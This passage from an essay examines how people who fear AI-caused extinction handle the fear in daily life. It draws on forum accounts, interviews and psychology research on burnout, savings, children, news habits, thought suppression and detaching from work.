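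Salamon thought the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. Her conclusion that people should mostly avoid burning themselves out depended less on this timing than on her view that nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. Her reasoning still works for someone with much shorter timelines, as long as they don't know what the sacrifice would achieve.

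She acknowledged that an emergency can also wake people up, as a brush with death sometimes does, so that they drop stale obligations and stop putting off seeing their friends. She suggested distinguishing this from the harmful kind of change by looking at whether a person exercises and takes an interest in new things, or lives on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), loved the post but objected to treating AI and daily life as "two different magisteria", or separate domains. He argued that a parent who wants a child to go to college should save money for it and also want to stop AI from killing the child first. He thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, that they were asking too little of themselves.

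Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but doubted that people's gut beliefs always follow their explicit ones. She was nervous about people who planned to have children "after the Singularity", because deep down they might be giving up on children. Around 2016 she wanted a child herself, but decided to wait because of short timelines and her work on AI safety. She consulted her gut feelings with every technique she knew, and most people she asked thought the decision was sound, even a few years later. She still ended up in what she called a "bleached out depression", which she attributed partly to the decision.

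This is one person's reconstruction, but it persuaded Bensinger to move towards her view on children. Salamon's case also complicates the idea that people only need to break down their compartments. Her timelines changed her choice, so she would pass the test above, but she came to regret that choice.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, questioned whether burnout was too common. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Their best option might be to try 60 and leave the field for good if they can't sustain it, especially if many more people will soon be available to do the work. He said he was very unsure about this.

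Salamon replied that she would agree if safety depended on one engineering project lasting a year or two. But she thought that no single project mattered that much, that managers' time was often the bottleneck, and that the work needed people who could notice when a plan had stopped making sense. She expected to find more of them among those averaging 35 hours a week. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because her contribution would be negligible after that, but thirteen years later she didn't think it was.

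Her reply is convincing about research that depends on judgment, but less so about running experiments someone else designed. Another commenter asked her to explain how an hour on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could help more than an extra hour thinking about AI. The request is reasonable, and her case for hobbies rests on her impressions of people she knew.

### The case for a normal life

Mowshowitz thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, would very likely destroy everything of value if people built it soon. Yet *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), his guide for people with similar fears, mostly argues against radical changes. He observes that many people cut the belief off from the rest of their minds and live as if there were no risk. He thinks they miss some opportunities, but that financial ruin, despair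 and rash attempts to help that speed up AI are much worse.

He mainly argued that people gain little happiness by sacrificing their normal future. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but after a year or so it feels empty. Even the shortest timelines he had seen left enough time for people to suffer from their debts and neglected friendships. Someone who borrows money until 2033 and intends to repay it gains little, because they have to start preparing now. He made an exception for mortgages, and thought it sensible to do the most important things on one's list a little earlier.

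Mowshowitz compared people worried about AI with the staff of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy in the Cold War. In a well-known story, for which he gave no source, they skipped their pension contributions because they thought they would probably die before they could spend the money. He conceded that perhaps they were not so crazy, given the close calls with nuclear war. Still, the missing savings would have hurt anyone who lived to retire. He thought that a small but real risk of nuclear war should not change most people's lives. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 80 percent will find the comparison less useful and has to rely on the argument about diminishing returns instead.

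He would not abandon an ordinary job yet either. He warned that people who go into AI to reduce the danger end up, by default, making the systems more capable. Someone who stays in accounting may therefore have thought about the risk and found no good way to help. He was firmer about children, whom he considered worth having "even if the world then ends", except for a very small number of people working on the problem. His answer would be the same at almost any probability of doom because he thinks a short life is better than none. People who reject that premise may reasonably decide differently.

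In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, described moving between a Fast World, where everything may change within a few years, and a Slow World, where she can let a day slip by because there will be others. She recommended living in the Slow World, even though she called it denial and compartmentalization. She thought people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live there.

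When a friend gets engaged, Sarah wants to look forward to decades of happiness with them, without a countdown in her head. She also worried that she would come to pity students and commuters for making plans, and that she would make impulsive decisions she would later regret, such as spending money or having sex. And she likes her life as it is, including drinking three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday and rewatching the same television shows.

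Most of this does not require denial. Sarah can picture her friend's long marriage without predicting it, just as the golfer can picture his shot without predicting it. Resisting impulsive decisions also makes sense on an accurate view, because the short timelines may be wrong. But Sarah also says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can, which is riskier. Someone who really believes there is always next year may put off a visit they would make this month if they took their own estimate seriously.

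### What people say they changed

Forum users have described their own choices in several threads. Those who reply are self-selected and may well be more worried than readers who don't, so their accounts show what some people do but not how many do it.

After their AI timelines became much shorter in 2020, one contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, on the EA Forum, opted out of workplace pensions and put off having a second child indefinitely, though both parents really wanted one. The contributor also spent two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child were in Boston. Another forum user sought counselling, took antidepressants, moved into AI work and threw more parties, but kept saving for retirement.

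In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, an alignment researcher said that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension. Some commenters still paid into their pensions, and one suggested that people working to reduce the risk could regard their savings as a performance bonus. Another regretted every contribution because of AI news from the previous week.

A LessWrong user kept a nine-to-five job and planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand. The user also decided against a mouth guard for teeth grinding, because the discomfort was immediate and the damage might never matter. The belief in AI doom clearly influenced that decision, but it wasn't the only consideration. Another user recommended a type of mouth guard that is worn only once every week or two after the first week.

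The same user had stopped worrying about dying from Covid or in a car, because the future now seemed less valuable. John-Clark Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines, because anyone who survives may live far longer than people do now, and a motorcycle accident could take away much more than 45 years of life. Levin also advised taking the family trip to Italy now, spending time with elderly relatives, and not rushing to have children, because he expects fertility medicine to be much better in the 2030s. Delaying children is risky, since a couple who wait may not get another chance if the medicine doesn't improve as expected.

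### Preparing for extinction or for unemployment

Expecting extinction gives people a reason to spend their money, but they may also expect AI to take their jobs, which is a reason to save. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Benjamin Todd (2024) called significant savings critical because he expected wages to collapse. Levin doubted that most of his readers had time to save enough to live on, though he endorsed an emergency fund. One white-collar worker on LessWrong considered retraining as a nurse but didn't know whether robots would soon take that job too, and didn't want nursing school to take up what might be the last few years.

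Fear of extinction is a reason to save less and fear of job loss is a reason to save more, but the two do not simply cancel out. Savings are useless after extinction but do no further harm, while a person who loses their income and has no savings is in serious trouble. Suppose the man in the example above is likely to lose his job, and this doubles the value of a pound saved for cruises from £1.50 to £3 because he may need it for rent. If there is a 50 percent chance he will never use the money, its average value rises from 75 pence to £1.50, and he should save it after all. If the chance is 90 percent, it is worth only 30 pence. Someone whose savings have not changed may therefore have considered both dangers and found reasons to save both more and less. To apply the test fairly, he has to change one estimate at a time.

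Some preparations don't depend on knowing which danger will come. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Ben Norman (2026) focused on futures that fall between little changing and everyone dying, such as those with a pandemic or a cyberattack on essential services. He recommended a reusable respirator, better passwords and backups, and enough food, water and medicine for a week or two. He would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on this, then go back to trying to prevent the disaster.

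## Keeping AI doom out of one's thoughts outside work, and the evidence on mental health

Suppose a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent doesn't think about it from the time he leaves work until the next morning. He may be denying the danger, so that by evening he more or less believes it doesn't exist. He may be limiting when he thinks about it, in which case he would still say 20 percent if his wife asked. Or he may have accepted it, so that the thought could come up during dinner without upsetting him much.

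Only denial changes what the researcher believes. Limiting changes where his attention goes, and acceptance changes how he reacts when the thought comes anyway. People easily confuse the three, as Sarah did when she called her Slow World denial. The researcher can limit and accept at the same time, and accepting the danger probably makes it easier to leave alone for an evening.

### Whether to look away

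In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the LessWrong user Ruby rejected Sarah's approach. Ruby compared expecting doom to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that the patient is everyone, and guessed the chance of things going well was perhaps 3 or 5 percent. Ruby had become a parent the year before and didn't know whether the child would reach adolescence.

Ruby argued that someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it might as well not believe in it. Ruby also argued that humanity is in danger largely because people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and that joining them is a poor response. Ruby considered it legitimate to change a painful feeling by making your beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, but not by drifting into a false belief or moving your attention in a way that makes you worse at dealing with the cause of the feeling. Ruby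 accepted gratitude journals, because they add good things alongside the bad ones, but not drugs or addictive video games.

People have to tolerate the feelings that remain, and Ruby thought they could tolerate nearly all of them. Ruby draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful emotions, and still enjoys meals, drives and time with the child while feeling dread. Fighting the dread makes it worse, and it is more likely to recede for a while when Ruby stops fighting it.

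The argument works against someone who never thinks about doom, but it is much weaker against the researcher, who thinks about it all day. By Ruby's rule, an evening off is illegitimate only if it makes the researcher worse at reducing the danger, and it may well make him better. Ruby partly conceded this, writing that the right amount of time to spend staring at doom is neither 0 nor 100 percent. Ruby thought most people were far too close to zero, and so chose to err towards looking too much, even if that caused some personal harm. Someone prone to rumination could reasonably err the other way.

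One commenter suspected that Ruby's approach resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep the belief in doom strong for as many hours a day as possible. The commenter cared about job, family and doom, in that order, and kept doom in its box, which the commenter called compartmentalizing and found helpful every day. A stranger's diagnosis based on a forum post is weak evidence, and Ruby had said that nobody needs to think about doom at every moment. But a person who treats facing doom as a duty needs a way to tell when they have done it enough, and Ruby admitted to having no exact answer.

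A mother in the effective altruism movement keeps trying to work out how the future might go and how likely each version is, but she is wary of dwelling on how she feels about it. She worries that doing so could permanently damage her ability to enjoy things and get work done, though she doesn't know whether that fear is realistic. The hardest idea for her to bear is that her son might not grow up. She compares her approach to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it, and thinks her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness.

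She also said that people in her movement say little about these feelings because they have no script to follow and fear sounding crazy or callous. She herself kept quiet mainly out of horror, and also because she didn't want to upset anyone. After someone pointed out that the silence can feel unnatural, she came to think that it makes the danger harder to come to terms with. If she is right, people who avoid talking about doom may find it harder to stop thinking about it.

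Her method mostly doesn't affect her beliefs. The exception is that she had barely considered the chance that AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, because she could not stand to imagine her son suffering. This aversion to thinking about a factual question, known as an "ugh field", does little harm unless she has to make a decision that depends on the answer.

Another EA Forum user described being at peace while thinking directly about doom. The user had stopped wanting the bad feeling to go away and stopped clinging to hope, but still meant to do as much as possible to prevent the disaster. They credited meditation, and pointed out that many people enjoy video games in which the player always dies in the end. They had also once kept fighting in a strategy game that seemed lost, and won after the opponent grew careless, though that story is a better argument against being certain of defeat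 than for being calm about it. The user warned that the calm might be a fluke and had trouble explaining how to achieve it, but the account suggests that a person can think about doom without distress, at least for a day.

A commenter replied that fury at the people who impose such risks on everyone else can be healthy too. The commenter added that when someone makes an alarming argument calmly, listeners often conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it.

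### Checking the news

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, thinks many people look at the danger in a way that keeps them afraid. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that encourages people to work on the world's most pressing problems, he described a friend who flies regularly but remains terrified of flying. Facing a fear usually weakens it, but this friend constantly checks the weather forecast and cancels or travels another way if it looks doubtful. When he lands safely, he learns only that flying is safe if he checks constantly and the weather is perfect. Greenberg thought people who keep checking stressful news do something similar, which stops them from getting used to the danger.

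Greenberg's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but added that following every development in AI doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg agreed, and guessed that at least 97 percent of the time an article only reminds the reader of a danger they already knew about. He said a reader who finds every new story upsetting hasn't fully adjusted to what they already know. Carlsmith made a similar point about estimates of the risk.

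By not checking for a week, a person can learn that they missed nothing they needed to act on. They can't learn from a quiet week that AI won't kill everyone, which limits the comparison with flying, since the friend could learn that planes rarely crash.

Greenberg recommended choosing one reliable source and ignoring the rest. He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and on many days he thinks even that isn't worth reading. He compared this to keeping every task on a single trusted list, which lets people stop trying to remember their tasks because they no longer have to wonder whether they missed one kept somewhere else. Similarly, someone who trusts a weekly AI newsletter to report anything important can stop watching for news. This limits attention without denial, because the person has arranged to hear bad news. The source has to suit the person's job, since someone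 who responds to security incidents at an AI company can't wait for a newsletter.

A forum user advised people without jobs in AI safety to contact their representatives in Congress every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about AI too much. The user found the subject more upsetting than poverty or animal suffering, and wondered whether this was because they had already compartmentalized those problems.

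To explain acceptance, Greenberg described a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving if they do everything right. A patient in denial insists everything will work out and may skip the treatment. Greenberg thought it healthier to accept fully that death is possible, stop mentally rebelling against it, and still do everything to prevent it. He also thought denial brings no peace, because the thought of dying keeps coming back and the patient has to keep fighting it off. He cited no study of patients for this, but psychologists have tested whether thoughts return when people push them away.

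### Trying not to think about something

In the best-known test of thought suppression, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*) asked 34 American students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes at a time, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Half first tried not to think of the bear and were then told to think of it, while the other half did the tasks in the opposite order. Students trying to avoid the thought still had it more than once a minute. When told to think of the bear, students who had started by avoiding it rang the bell or mentioned the bear about 22 times in five minutes, compared with about 16 times for those who had started by thinking of it. In a second experiment, this rebound was weaker among students who had a specific other thought to turn to.

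Many therapists came to believe that suppressing thoughts is harmful, but the evidence for a rebound, in which a suppressed thought later returns more often, is weak. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviewed the research and concluded that psychologists have not convincingly shown that the effect exists. *Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found a rebound on average, but the results went the other way in 46 percent of cases. The average effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. People usually have a thought less often while they are suppressing it, unless they also have to concentrate on something else.

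Another kind of experiment gives more encouraging results. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try not to think of the second. They later remember the suppressed words less well than words they were never reminded of. Niczyporuk found that this result replicates fairly well in healthy people, though a meta-analysis found no significant effect among people with mental health problems or high levels of symptoms.

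In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) applied the method to people's own fears during the Covid pandemic. They trained 120 adults from 16 countries over three days, randomly assigning 61 to suppress thoughts of future events they feared and 59 to suppress thoughts of neutral ones. Participants looked at a reminder of an event for four seconds, recognized what it referred to and then stopped themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each event.

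The suppressed fears did not rebound. Immediately afterwards, people found them less vivid and less upsetting than similar fears they had left alone. Six of the 61 found their suppressed fears more vivid than before, but five said the same of the fears they hadn't suppressed. On a combined measure of mental health, the group that suppressed fears improved more than the other group, though the difference was barely statistically significant. After three months, the two groups no longer differed on this measure. But people who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than at the start, and those who had initially been most anxious improved the most.

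This is some evidence that the researcher won't make himself worse by declining to follow a frightening thought. It doesn't show that he should avoid all reminders, since the participants faced the reminder every time. Their fears had to be specific episodes in their own lives that could happen within two years and last no more than a day, such as failing an exam. Extinction at an unknown date and by unknown means would not qualify. Just after the training, people recalled fewer details of the events they had suppressed, which could be a drawback for someone whose job is to think through how AI might cause a disaster.

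None of these experiments tested beliefs about AI doom. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, lists fear for humanity's survival as one form of anxiety about AI, and suggests that a tendency to expect catastrophe and a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce it. A therapist might therefore ask the researcher to examine the evidence for his belief, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. Greenberg warned that this is usually unhelpful for people who have already thought hard about the evidence and still consider the danger serious.

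Suppression also suits some people better than others. Niczyporuk thought that people with post-traumatic stress or obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose unwanted thoughts return however hard they try to stop them, may be better off not using it. Clinical guidelines for both disorders recommend exposure therapy, in which people deliberately face the distressing thoughts. Niczyporuk's caution could apply to the student with a history of obsessive rumination, who believed in doom explicitly before coming to believe it at a gut level.

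Niczyporuk argued that it is safer to suppress a thought temporarily than permanently, because a person who suppressed the wrong thought can return to it. Therapists sometimes ask people who worry too much to postpone worrying until a set time and place. A researcher who tries to think about extinction only during office hours is doing something similar. *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective* (Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technique appears to work for people without a disorder, but that early studies of people with generalized anxiety disorder did not find that it reduced their worry.

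### Switching off after work

Greenberg's team also surveyed people who work on existential risks, factory farming or building the effective altruism community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and people dropped out, and Rodriguez (2026) put the total at roughly 80. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Their most common problem was trouble switching off after work, which 68 percent reported. Burnout affected 59 percent, and 54 percent reported anxiety or worry about their work. Only 22 percent chose fear of their own or other people's death. Although 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving, very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

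The survey did not measure compartmentalization, so it cannot show whether compartmentalizing helps. A forum user asked what the people with the fewest problems were doing differently. Even if those people think less about doom in the evenings, that may be because feeling well makes it easier to stop thinking about work.

The survey had no comparison group either. On the EA Forum, one person compared its figures with those from several studies of early-career academics:

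| Problem | People in the survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

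This person suspected that much of the distress comes from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. People in AI safety may prefer to blame the importance of their work because that is more flattering. Someone else replied that academia is known for bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar figures suggest that the work itself causes distress. The first person answered that many people in AI safety also move between short fellowships and temporary grants. In one group of 18 trainees, a third were doing independent research five months after their funding extension ended, and 17 percent were unemployed.

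The studies asked different questions, so the table is only a rough guide, though it does show that people can have most of these problems without believing that the world may end. The low figure for fear of death also fits the ordinary explanation but doesn't prove it, because the belief that everyone could die may be what makes it hard for someone to stop working. A better test would compare people with similar jobs and contracts but very different estimates of the risk.

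If ordinary job strain explains much of the problem, research on other workers becomes more relevant. Psychologists use the term "detachment" for not thinking about work during time off. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) combined 91 samples with 38,124 employees. People who detached more were less exhausted, slept better and were more satisfied with their lives, though the differences were small to medium. On average, they did not differ reliably in physical signs of stress or in motivation. These are correlations, and people in demanding jobs detach less, so the jobs may account for some of the exhaustion.

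People can learn to detach, at least to some extent. *Promoting recovery in daily life*, the plan for a trial of one training programme, cites a meta-analysis in which training increased detachment by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. That figure does not measure whether people felt better.

Detachment research also treats all thoughts about work alike. *My Mind is Working Overtime* points out that someone happily turning over an interesting problem counts as poorly detached, just like someone brooding over a quarrel with a colleague. This may help explain why Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah found that people who detached more were somewhat less creative. If the researcher thinks of a new test while cooking, he has little reason to push the idea away. He has more reason to set aside the thought that everyone at the table may be dead in ten years, since he has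 had it many times and can do nothing about it until morning.
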